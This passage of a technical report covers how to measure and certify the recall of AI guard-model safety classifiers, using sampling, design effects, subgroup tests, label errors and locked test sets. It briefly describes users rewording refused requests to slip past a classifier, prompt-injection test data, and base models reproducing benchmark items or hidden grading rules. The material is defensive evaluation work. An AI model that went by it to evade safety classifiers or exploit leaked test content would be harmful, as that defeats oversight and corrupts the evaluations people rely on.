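A classifier that flags items scoring 0.70 or more probably misses more positives among unflagged items scoring 0.60 than among those scoring 0.01, so testers can search more thoroughly where misses are likely. *Agent Skills in the Wild* similarly oversamples skills with scripts, which make up 11.5% of the population but 40% of its sample.

In stratified sampling, testers divide the items into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each at a rate they choose. They give each labelled item a weight, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number of items labelled there. An item from a stratum where they labelled one in a hundred has a weight of 100, because it stands for 100 items. Adding the weights of all the positives gives an estimate of the total number of positives. This is what the method might look like for the million items:

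| Stratum | Items | Labelled | Weight | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, score 0.70 or more | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged, score 0.30 to 0.70 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Unflagged, score below 0.30 | 990,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 1,000 / 1,030, or 0.971, from 15,900 labels. If the reviewers had found one positive in the last stratum, the estimate would have fallen to 0.885. That positive would have been one of 16 misses found, but it would have accounted for 100 of the 130 estimated misses.

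A common measure of this problem is Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 16 misses it is 130² / 10,060, or about 1.7. The estimated number of misses is roughly as uncertain as an estimate from two equally weighted observations.

A sample of 9,900 items from the last stratum with no positives is still consistent with up to 298 positives among the stratum's 990,000 items. Even if the estimate of 30 misses in the middle stratum were exact, the lower bound for recall would be at most about 0.75. Stratification gives a good estimate with few labels, but a high lower bound still requires many labels from any large group of items that could contain misses.

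Testers can also give every item its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. A language model labels the selected items, and the system weights each one by the inverse of its selection probability. Weighting can't make up for items that could never be selected, so the system adds a small constant to the risk score to give every item some chance. In three policy areas, sampling this way raised the share of positives in the sample by factors of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

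The sample should favour high scores only up to a point. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them positive, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the score to choose items narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it. Using the squared score narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the actual sample. Using the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few items with very low scores had enormous weights.

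The Pinterest system measures prevalence, not recall. Wei and colleagues show that recall can be calculated from prevalence by dividing the number of violations a platform acts on by the estimated total. This is useful only if the prevalence estimate is very precise. If the guard model in the running example flags 950 positives and the estimated total is 1,000 give or take 10%, recall could be anywhere from 0.86 to 1.

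Testers should also be careful about using the guard model's own score to choose the sample. The guard model's most serious errors are positives that it scores very low, and those are the items the sample is least likely to include. A score from a different model, perhaps averaged with the guard model's, would make these errors easier to find.

Some teams cap very large weights to stabilize the estimate. Gao and colleagues do this in their audits at Pinterest and report unweighted figures as a secondary check. Capping is reasonable for monitoring, but it biases recall upwards because the misses with the largest weights count for less than they should. For a safety claim, testers could instead set a minimum sampling rate in advance, which limits the weights without this bias.

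*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) shows how much the weights can matter. The study used a language model to find security rules in the instruction files that developers write for the coding agent Claude Code. The model classified 3,791 passages as unrelated to security, 726 as security rules with no matching built-in control, and 144 as security rules with one. Two annotators labelled 60 passages from each group, so each labelled passage from the first group had a weight of about 63, and each from the last had a weight of 2.4.

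The model's weighted recall for security rules was 0.672, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.867. The published figures imply that it missed six security rules among the 180 labelled passages. When weighted, those six represent about 380 misses among all the passages. One fewer miss in the labelled sample would have raised the estimate to about 0.71, and one more would have lowered it to about 0.64. Without weights, the same labels would give a recall of about 0.95.

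Adjusting the sampling weights as labels come in can make the search even more efficient. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) presents a method that selects items in batches, using the labels from each batch to choose the next. The method can estimate recall and several other measures, but testers have to keep the selection probabilities for every batch because the final estimate depends on them.

### Positives from other sources

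The methods above make positives more common in the sample, but the testers know by how much and can correct for it. They can't do this when positives come from a keyword search or are made up by an expert, because nobody knows the chance that a given message from the population would be included. The binomial calculations still work if the examples are independent draws from the source, but the results describe that source, not the service's traffic.

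A test set built by keyword search supports claims only about messages that contain the keywords. This can be a serious restriction, because a classifier may also miss people who describe violence indirectly. Yan measured the gap by having an annotator read 50 instruction files in full. The keyword search had found 63 of the 95 security rules in those files, or 66.3%, with an interval from 48.8% to 82.0%. The rules it missed included some that developers wrote as flat statements. The recall of 0.672 therefore applies only to rules that the search retrieved. Multiplying it by the search's 66.3% suggests that the complete process finds about 45% of the rules.

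Testers can reduce this problem by also sampling messages without keywords. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did so in a search for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, where the prevalence was near 1 in 1,000. The researchers ran their model on some of the reports that the keyword filter had rejected and checked the ones it flagged. They combined the results from all years because one chance finding could change a single year's rate severalfold. Since they checked only flagged reports, they could still overlook positives that neither the filter nor the model caught.

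User reports are evidence only about harmful content that somebody saw, objected to and reported. Dobi and colleagues note that users under-report many harms and that some people don't report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed reports. The gap between reports and prevalence is probably wider for a private chatbot, because usually the only person who sees a request for help with violence is the person who wrote it.

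Experts can write test requests for harms that are too rare or too new to appear in a sample of traffic. If a guard model catches all 59 independently written requests, this supports a recall of at least 0.95 for requests that the same experts would write under the same instructions. Experts tend to know the policy well and may write clearer violations than ordinary users do, but they may also know more about disguising a request. Recall on real traffic could therefore be lower or higher.

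Synthetic positives represent only what a particular language model produces from a particular set of prompts. Generating the 2,995 positives that a zero-miss test of 0.999 recall requires is easy, but passing the test would only support the claim that the guard model catches 99.9% of that generator's output. Recall on other text can differ, as when the Mistral classifier dropped three points on paraphrased prompts in BELLS-O.

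These sources are still useful, as long as testers report them separately. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models understand people from long-running conversations, is a good example. It has 1,227 messages chosen without regard to whether they require memory of earlier conversations, and 373 chosen because they do. Only rates from the first group describe ordinary traffic, and a pooled rate would describe neither population. A guard-model team could likewise publish one recall figure for positives from a random sample and another for positives its experts wrote, with the count for each.

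These samples provide little information about how well the classifier detects people who change their behaviour to avoid it. The calculations assume that the positives come from the same population before and after the classifier goes into service. But a person whose request is refused can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 95% chance of being caught, at least one of the first 14 would probably get through, and someone who learns from each refusal could succeed sooner. Over time, real traffic contains more of the wordings that work, while the test set still contains the old ones. Recall measured on last month's messages therefore describes performance on people who had not yet adapted to this classifier. Measuring resistance to people who adapt requires a separate test in which skilled attackers have a stated number of attempts.

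### An upper limit from confirmed misses

A service that has been running for a while usually knows about some of its misses. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that a platform can use these to calculate a maximum for its recall without drawing any sample. Let T be the number of violations the platform correctly removed, and C the number of items it first left up and later removed after a confirmed user report. There may be other misses that nobody reported, so

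recall ≤ T / (T + C)

In one example, a platform makes a million automated removals and confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall can't be higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 87.7%, so the platform can't have met a published target of 95% for that period. As a rule of thumb, recall is below 95% if confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of correct removals.

User reports are a poor basis for estimating recall, but they don't have to be representative for this ceiling to hold. If users report only a tenth of the misses, C is too small and the ceiling is too high, but it is still valid. T must include violations removed by every system that covers the same content, or the ceiling will be too low. T must also be an upper bound, so an ordinary audit estimate won't do. The later removals must be corrections under the same policy and evidence, so removals caused by a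 rule change don't count. Agarwal and colleagues allow for a share of false corrections, and in the example, recall could reach 95% only if more than 62% of the 140,000 corrections were false. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not tried the method on a real platform's records.

The ceiling can disprove a claim of high recall but can't support one. If nobody reports a miss, the ceiling is 100%, whether the true recall is 99% or 50%. A platform could raise its ceiling by making reports harder to submit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that a period without a contradiction should count as unexamined, not clean. Approving a guard model requires evidence that misses are few, which means searching the unflagged messages.

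The method is also weak when a classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose the service in the running example has not checked its 10,949 flagged messages, so all of them could be positive. It would need 577 confirmed misses in one day to show that recall is below 0.95, although only 1,000 positives arrive that day. If an audit established that at most 950 of the flagged messages were positive, 51 confirmed misses would be enough.

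## Dependent examples, subgroups and wrong labels

Suppose the guard model catches all 300 positives the testers found. If the 300 are independent draws, the lower bound for recall is 0.990. But perhaps only 30 users sent them, ten messages each. People tend to repeat their own phrasing, so a model that catches one message from a user will probably catch the other nine, and a model that misses one may miss several. The test is then equivalent to between 30 and 300 independent results.

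### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s. For groups of m examples it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the within-group correlation, not the true recall it stood for in the power calculations. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. At ρ = 0, two messages from one user are as independent as two from different users, while at ρ = 1, the model catches all of a user's messages or none of them. If a model misses 5% of positives and ρ = 0.3, then once it has missed one message from a user, the chance that it misses any other message from that user is about 34%.

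The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the design effect. Groups of ten with ρ = 0.3 have a design effect of 3.7, so 300 positives carry about as much information as 81 independent ones.

| How 300 positives are grouped | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of 3 | 250 | 188 | 107 |
| 30 groups of 10 | 158 | 81 | 33 |
| 10 groups of 30 | 77 | 31 | 11 |

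Labelling more messages from the same users helps very little. With 30 users and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size stays below 100 (30 divided by 0.3) however many messages each user sends.

When groups differ in size, testers often put the average size into the formula. This can greatly overstate the effective sample size if one user dominates. Suppose one user sent 100 of the 300 positives and 200 others sent one each. The average is 1.5 messages per user, which gives an effective sample size of 261. The correct m for uneven groups is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of examples. Here m is 34, and the effective sample size is only 28. Keeping one random message per user would leave 201 independent positives, a much larger effective sample. But it would measure recall for the average user instead of the average message, and testers would have to state this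 in their claim.

### How strong the correlation is in practice

Few evaluations of guard models publish a value of ρ, but related work gives a rough idea of its size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Test data for a guard model that checks a chatbot's answers would be similar if testers sampled many answers per prompt.

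Variants of one question can be much more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions built from each rule. The correlation within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the model, and the benchmark had an effective sample size of about 130. For a model with a score of 75%, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

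*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same correction to safety prompts, which developers often produce from a modest number of templates. With 25 paraphrases per template, even a correlation of 0.1 leaves only about 29% of the nominal sample size. A search for near-duplicates may not reveal this dependence. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents that a chatbot retrieves. None of its 311 malicious test examples closely resembled a training example in wording. But the language model that wrote the data reused a limited set of attack phrases across many documents, so the same attack templates appear in both the training and test data.

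Kaur also shows how a report can blur the difference between counting prompts and counting answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts and five answers to each, and counts four prompts as failures. Four out of 328 is a valid result for prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

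### From effective sample size to a lower bound

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula gives only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate and not the chance of a perfect score. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets recall vary from group to group according to a beta distribution. For 30 users with ten positives each, no misses and ρ = 0.3, that model gives a lower bound of 0.977. The binomial formula with an effective sample size of 81 gives 0.964, which is too low here, but the ordinary bound of 0.990 is clearly too high. A different assumption about how recall varies between users would change the beta-binomial bound.

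The testers can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, since results that never vary have no correlation to measure. They need a value from an earlier test or the development set, or a deliberately high guess.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) tested several corrections by simulation. The simulated classifier caught 90% of texts on average, but this rate varied from person to person, and ρ was about 0.1. With around three texts per person, 95% intervals from a bootstrap that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 92% of the time, even with an adjustment for small samples. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals based on the effective sample size contained it 93.0% of the time.

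A further correction for the small number of people brought this to 94.7%. It multiplies the effective sample size by (z/t)², where z is the usual normal critical value and t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. For a one-sided 95% bound with 30 people, the correction lowers an effective sample size of 81 to 76. With five people, it lowers the effective sample size by about 40%.

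Anglin allows an exception when a classifier will only ever run on the people already in the data. In that case, the differences between those people are part of what the test should measure, and there is no wider group to generalize to. A public chat service gains new users every day, so its testers can't use this exception.

### Certifying cases instead of images

Testers can avoid estimating ρ by counting each group once. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that dismisses breast-screening cases without a radiologist's review. The software scores each of the several X-ray images in a case, gives the case the highest of those scores, and dismisses the case only if that score is below a threshold.

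One of Shafie and colleagues' two datasets has 149 cancer cases, which contain 337 images labelled positive. If the software missed nothing, the 149 cases would support a recall of at least 0.980 with 95% confidence. Treating the 337 images as independent would raise that to 0.991 without adding any patients. The researchers therefore calculate exact bounds only for cases. They also report how many single images would fall below the threshold, but give no bounds for those figures because images from one examination show the same patient and were taken under the same conditions.

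Their certificate limits the cancer rate among dismissed cases, which is not the same as recall. At the stricter of two settings, the software dismissed 19.74% of 4,797 test cases, and the upper bound for cancer among the dismissed cases was 0.70% with 99% confidence. For comparison, 2.5% of all the test cases had cancer. The published numbers imply that the software missed one of 119 cancers, which gives a lower bound on recall of 0.945, also with 99% confidence.

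The rule for combining results has to match what happens after an alarm. In breast screening, one suspicious image is enough to send the whole case to a radiologist. When a guard model blocks messages one at a time, blocking one attempt does not stop the others, and a single miss may be all a user needs. Testers could therefore count a user as caught only if the model flags every one of that user's positives. If there are 30 users and no misses, the lower bound on the share of users caught is 0.905. This bound needs no estimate of ρ as long as the users are independent.

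### Recall for each category and language

Overall recall is an average, so a small group has little effect on it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives, 900 in English and 100 in other languages. The guard model misses 9 of the English messages and 25 of the others. With 34 misses in total, it passes the test for an overall minimum of 0.95, which allows 38 misses, even though it missed a quarter of the non-English positives.

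If overall recall is r and a subgroup makes up a share s of the positives, the subgroup's recall could be as low as 1 − (1 − r)/s, or zero if that is negative. With an overall recall of 0.95, recall could be as low as 0.50 in a language that accounts for 10% of positives, and zero in one that accounts for 5%.

A detector's recall on a large class can reveal little about its performance on a small one. Rai's detector sorts retrieved text into safe, suspicious and malicious, and it recalled 99.4% of the 311 malicious test examples. It labelled only one of the six suspicious test examples correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.564 for recall on that class. Rai reports this result and calls the estimate too noisy to support a strong claim. The result is less alarming than it looks, because the detector labelled four of the other five suspicious examples as malicious and only one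 as safe. But the lower bound for flagging five of six is 0.42, which is too low to establish good protection.

Making a separate claim about each subgroup multiplies the number of positive examples needed. A test of 0.95 recall that allows no misses takes 59 positives, so testing each of Llama Guard 4's thirteen harm categories separately would take 767. Testing every category separately in each of eight languages would take 6,136.

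If the testers approve the model only when every subgroup passes, each subgroup's test can use the full 5% error probability. A model that falls short in any subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. The testers have to divide the 5% among the subgroups if they want to publish thirteen bounds and be 95% confident that all of them hold. If they divide it equally, the zero-miss test needs 109 positives per subgroup, or 1,417 in total.

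The greater difficulty is that even a good model is unlikely to pass every zero-miss test. A model with a true recall of 0.99 in all thirteen categories has a 55% chance of passing each test, but only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of passing all thirteen. Using 208 positives and allowing five misses per category raises the chance of passing all thirteen to about 78%, but requires 2,704 positives in total.

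Collecting enough examples also takes longer for rare subgroups. If a language accounts for 2% of positives, testers need about 2,950 randomly drawn positives to find 59 in that language. They can instead search that language's traffic more heavily, as long as they weight the results when calculating overall recall. If they still can't find enough positives, they can combine related categories and make a claim about the combined group, or state that they make no claim about the rare category.

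### Wrong labels

All of these calculations assume that the labels are right. Suppose 3% of the examples labelled positive are really harmless. A perfect guard model passes them, and the scoring counts each one as a miss, so its measured recall comes out at about 97%. More generally,

measured recall = (1 − e) × r + e × f

where e is the share of labelled positives that are really negative, r is the true recall and f is the share of the mislabelled examples that the model flags.

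A model with a true recall of 0.98 would then have a measured recall of about 0.951 if it flagged none of the mislabelled examples. Its chance of passing the test that has 336 positives and allows ten misses would fall from 92% with clean labels to about 5% with 3% of the labels wrong. Increasing the sample size doesn't fix this, and even a perfect model would fall short of a minimum recall of 0.99. The drop in measured recall disappears if the model repeats the labellers' mistakes, which can happen when its training labels came from the same people or the same labelling model.

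This kind of error usually makes a good classifier look worse. The opposite error, a real positive labelled negative, can make a classifier look better. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 true positives, and the labellers mark 100 of the subtlest as harmless. The guard model catches 873 of the 900 they labelled correctly but only 50 of the other 100. Its measured recall is 0.970, but its true recall is 0.923. The scoring counts the 50 subtle positives the model missed as true negatives and the 50 it caught as false alarms. If the labelling errors were unrelated to difficulty, the test would lose 100 positives but recall would not be biased.

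Dropping disputed examples has a similar effect. One language model generated and labelled Rai's data, and a second, from a different family, relabelled every example without seeing the first label. They agreed on 95% of all examples but on only 659 of the 740 in the test set, and the headline recall covers only those 659. The disagreements were concentrated among ambiguous examples. Excluding them broke up about half of the test set's matched pairs, in which the same sentence is harmless in one document and malicious in another. When Rai scored all 120 pairs using the first model's labels, the detector labelled 87.5% of the individual examples correctly, compared with 97.4% on the agreed set. The exclusions probably removed some bad labels, but they also removed many of the examples the detector was built to handle.

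Collecting more ratings from the same language model does little to correct wrong labels, because repetition averages out random variation but not consistent mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found repeated ratings of the same item so strongly correlated that, on one benchmark, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. Going from ten ratings to twenty would add the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent rating.

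A human check of the labels is more useful if it covers a random sample of examples with each label and each model decision. Reviewers who recheck only the misses can correct label errors that count against the model but can't find those that favour it, so their corrections can only raise measured recall.

### When experts disagree

For some examples there is no obvious right answer to recover. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied this problem in gallbladder surgery. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should expose the anatomy in a standard way known as the critical view of safety. Their software watches the operation and either confirms that the view is sufficient or asks the surgeon to keep checking. The dangerous error is to confirm an insufficient view, so insufficient views are the positives here and each wrongful confirmation is a miss. (Xiang and colleagues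 use "sensitivity" for something else, the share of sufficient views that the software confirms.)

Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video, and the majority on each of three criteria decided the label. Of the 495 insufficient videos in the development data, 135 were disputed, meaning that one of the three experts had judged the view sufficient. The test data had 238 insufficient videos, 39 of them disputed.

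The standard method sets a threshold at which the software wrongly confirms 10% of insufficient videos on average. Overall it worked as intended, and the software wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient videos. But it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos and 17 of the 199 clear ones, so recall was about 0.79 for disputed videos and 0.91 for clear ones.

Xiang and colleagues then used a stricter threshold, which they call certified. They chose it on the development videos, using exact binomial tests to show with 90% confidence that the wrongful confirmation rate was at most 10%. This limit had to hold among all insufficient videos, among disputed ones, and in each of six groups defined by country or equipment vendor. The threshold also had to limit confirmations that came too early. The same threshold applies to every video because nobody in the operating theatre knows how a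 panel would vote. The team uses the experts' votes only to set it.

| Threshold | Insufficient videos wrongly confirmed | Disputed videos wrongly confirmed | Sufficient videos confirmed on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 of 238 | 8 of 39 | 35% |
| Certified | 7 of 238 | 2 of 39 | 10% |

The protection removed more than two-thirds of the useful confirmations. Even with it, 7 of the 15 videos that the certified software confirmed were insufficient, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim that the software is ready for clinical use. The test also didn't prove that the 10% limit holds for disputed videos, because two wrongful confirmations out of 39 give an upper bound of 15.3%. That bound assumes the videos are independent, but some came from the same hospitals.

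One objection is that the panel is noisy, and three other experts might have approved some of the disputed videos that count against the software. Xiang and colleagues estimate with a statistical model that, for software about as accurate as theirs, a majority of the full expert pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos that the software confirms at the standard threshold. By that standard, a little over half of these misses would be real, and many of the others would come from the choice of panel. The estimate depends on the model because three votes per video don't show how all twenty experts would vote. Xiang and colleagues reply that a safety check shouldn't confirm a view that an independent panel would probably reject.

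Guard-model teams face the same choice when two labellers call a message a request for violence and a third calls it dark humour. They can keep the individual votes and report recall separately for disputed positives, which then form a subgroup with its own minimum size. At the 90% confidence that Xiang and colleagues use, a group needs at least 22 examples to support a 10% limit on its miss rate, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. Their 135 disputed development videos were therefore too few for a 1% limit. A dataset that records only the majority label can't support any limit for disputed cases.

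## What is locked in a test set, and when it becomes a new version

Suppose a test in the running example has 336 positives and allows ten misses, and the guard model misses 12. The testers reread those 12 messages, decide that three were harmless, and remove them. The model now has nine misses among 333 positives and passes. But the testers looked for wrong labels only where a correction could help the model, and only after they knew the result. To prevent this, a lock has to cover more than the text of the messages.

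### The parts of a lock

Testers have to finalize some parts of a test before it starts, hide others from developers, and do both for still others.

| Part | In the running example | Fixed before the test | Hidden from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | the text of each message | yes | yes |
| Labels | each labeller's vote and the final decision | yes | yes |
| Inclusion rules | English messages from September, one per user | yes | no |
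| Labelling policy | what counts as a request for help with serious violence | yes | no |
| Threshold | flag at a score of 0.70 or more | yes | no |
| Scoring code | a message without a verdict counts as a miss | yes | no |
| Per-example results | which positives the model missed | produced by the test | yes |

Developers need to know the labelling policy, because the guard model has to apply it. They usually choose the threshold themselves, but must do so before the test. The per-example results are as sensitive as the messages, since a developer who reads the missed messages knows what to fix.

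The scoring code is easy to overlook when locking a test set. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), US Food and Drug Administration guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, recommends that manufacturers justify the scoring process scientifically and fix it before the evaluation begins. The software might get credit for finding a tumour if the centre of its mark falls inside the tumour, or only if the mark and the tumour overlap by some minimum area. The same marks on the same scans can produce a different recall under each rule. For a guard model, how missing verdicts are treated can matter as much, and in the earlier example it changed recall by about two points.

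### The lock box proposal

In *I Tried a Bunch of Things* (2016), Skocik, Collins and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists keep part of their data in a "lock box". Researchers would set this data aside at the start and not use it until they had settled every step of the analysis, from cleaning the recordings to choosing the model's settings. Ideally they would open the box once, when the paper was ready to submit, and publish the result alongside the result from the tuning data.

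Skocik and colleagues demonstrated their proposal on recordings of electrical brain activity from 30 people who were watching for two kinds of target on a screen. They used a classifier to predict from each recording which kind the person had seen. They put 15% of the recordings in a lock box and tuned the classifier on the rest with an automated search, which made small random changes to the weights for different frequencies and kept the best version in each of 200 rounds. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.50. Over 15 repetitions, the average AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.59 on the tuning data but went from 0.50 to 0.48 on the lock box. When they shuffled the labels, which left nothing to learn, the tuning AUC still rose from 0.50 to 0.63,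 while the lock box AUC went from 0.52 to 0.49.

The search kept choosing whatever scored best on the same recordings, which inflated its results even though it had used cross-validation. In cross-validation, the classifier repeatedly trains on one part of the data and is scored on the rest. Many researchers regard this as protection against inflated results.

If the lock box gives a disappointing result and the researchers want to try another analysis, they should refill it with new data, or with data they set aside at the beginning for that purpose. Dividing the old data again isn't enough. Skocik and colleagues also allow researchers to open a box several times if they correct the statistics for the number of openings, but they give no formula for the correction. They point out that a lock box reveals overfitting but doesn't prevent it. A team can still spend a year tuning a model to noise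 before it opens the box and finds out.

A locked test set is different from a locked algorithm, which is the term engineers and regulators use for software that stays the same after approval. A guard model can be locked in this sense even if its only recall figure comes from its own training data. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI software that manufacturers may change in ways the agency has authorised in advance. Such software isn't locked, but its manufacturer still needs test data that the developers haven't used.

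Public competitions often hide the test labels but return a score for each entry, which entrants can use to improve their next one. Some competitions therefore base the final ranking on other data, which the organisers keep confidential or release only in the last few days. Skocik and colleagues recall a company firing a lead scientist over a breach of a competition's access rules.

If a team is allowed to choose between two candidates after seeing their scores on a dataset, that dataset is a development set, not a locked test set, even if the team uses it only once a year.

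### Which control stops which leak

A test set leaks most directly when a developer reads its messages. To prevent this, a company can appoint a custodian outside the development team to hold the set, run the finished model and return only the figures that both sides agreed on beforehand. The custodian should run the model on separate machines, because the developers' server would receive every test message and could log it. The people who label test messages should not also write training examples, because they may copy test messages into them from memory.

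An access log makes repeated use of the test set visible, though it can't prevent a leak. It records the date, person, model and result of each run. A reader who sees one pass in the published report and four failed versions in the log will trust the pass less.

A file hash makes silent changes to the test set detectable. A hash is a short string that a standard function, such as SHA-256, computes from a file's contents. Changing a single label changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. The custodian can publish the hash before the test while keeping the file secret. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the same. The hash doesn't show whether the labels are right or who has read them. Hashes of the model and the scoring code belong in the same record, since a change to either could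 also alter the result.

Testers can also bias a result through choices they make after seeing it, so they should register a plan before they open the set. The plan should include the test-set version, the model and threshold, the number of positives, the misses allowed, how missing verdicts will be counted and any subgroups the testers will make separate claims about. It should also cover label checks. If the testers of the 336 positives had planned to have every label rechecked by people who didn't know which messages the model had missed, they could have corrected errors in both directions. Rechecking only after a failed test is biased even with blinded labellers, because nobody looks for errors after a pass.

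Overlap checks look for test examples that are also in the training data. The custodian should run them, because developers would need access to the test messages to do it. Exact copies are easy to find, but rewordings are harder. Even a test set with no close rewordings of training examples can share attack templates with the training data, as Rai's detector showed.

Text that appears in both the training data and the test set should sometimes stay in the test set. If real users paste a well-known jailbreak from the training data into the chat, those messages are part of the population, and a test set without them would measure recall only on less familiar messages. But if a copy is in the test set because somebody drew both sets from the same public collection, it provides little evidence about real traffic. A team can specify in the inclusion rules how to treat copies, and report recall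 with and without them.

### Test examples in a base model's training data

A company's controls can't undo exposure that happened before it built the classifier. Developers often make a guard model by further training a base model, a general language model that may come from another company and has learned from enormous amounts of text. That text may have included the test set, even if none of the guard model's developers have seen it.

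*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence that this happens to public benchmarks, across four base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers showed a model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, though none of that text was in the prompt. One model reproduced a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble".

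A test item counted as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing. By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA.

The researchers also rescored each model with every leaked example marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those examples without having seen them, so the detected leaks added at most 16.6 points to its average.

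A search that finds no leaks is weak evidence that a test set is clean, because a model can also benefit from examples that it doesn't reproduce. ERNIE reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, although it is built on the HumanEval problems. HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions, and an example counted only if the solution matched too, so the figure is probably low mainly because of the matching rule, rather than because the problems were new to the model.

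Some of the evidence concerns grading rules that were meant to be hidden from the model. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach and doesn't specify the vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it worked on tasks normally, its output contained apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A language model counted these cases, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats them as signs of exposure, a weaker finding than the word-for-word copies.

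All 20 benchmarks in the base-model experiment are public, so the results don't show that private test sets leak. A guard-model test set drawn from private traffic should be much safer, but it could still leak if the service passes its chat logs to the people who train the next base model, or sends test messages to an outside company's model for labelling. Test sets that borrow from public collections, such as BELLS-O, are more exposed. The best protection is to use messages people wrote after the base model's training data was collected, and to give both dates in the claim.

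### What medical regulators ask for

Regulators of medical software have dealt with these problems for longer than guard-model teams have. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) lists ten principles issued jointly by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Health Canada and FDA. The fourth is that training and test data should be independent, and that developers should consider every likely source of dependence, including the patient, how the data were acquired and the site. For a guard model, the corresponding sources would be the user, how the messages were collected and the service they came from. The eighth is that developers carry out statistically sound test plans that produce evidence independently of the training data. The principles contain no minimum sample size and don't address test set reuse.

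FDA's radiology guidance does address it. FDA discourages repeated tests on the same data, because an algorithm can become tuned to them whether or not anybody intends it, and encourages manufacturers to collect new cases for each new or modified algorithm. But it recognises that scans are hard to acquire. A manufacturer may therefore propose to reuse some cases if it can show that this doesn't bias the results unreasonably. The recommended controls are:

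- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time
- retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods
- set a small, fixed limit on how often a case can be used
- keep a "firewall" around the data, so that only summary results leave the team responsible for the regulatory assessment
- log every access, with the person, the test conditions and the summary result

The firewall follows a practice from clinical trials, where the people who may propose changes to a trial don't see its interim comparisons. Developers may still learn the overall result, so the firewall doesn't stop all feedback. FDA also doesn't say how small the fixed limit should be.

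The manufacturer also needs an audit trail showing that it kept training and test cases separate, that it fixed the algorithm before the test, and how often it had used the same cases to test other designs, including tests whose results it never reported to the agency. It should report performance separately for reused and new cases. There may be few new cases, and so a wide confidence interval, but much better performance on the reused cases suggests that the algorithm was tuned to them.

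FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a companion document, covers studies in which doctors use the software. Under this guidance, a manufacturer that has changed only how the software displays its marks may be able to reuse the old scans with a new group of doctors. If the manufacturer has trained the algorithm further, FDA encourages new scans. A guard-model team could likewise reuse its test set after redesigning a warning screen and collect new test examples after retraining the model.

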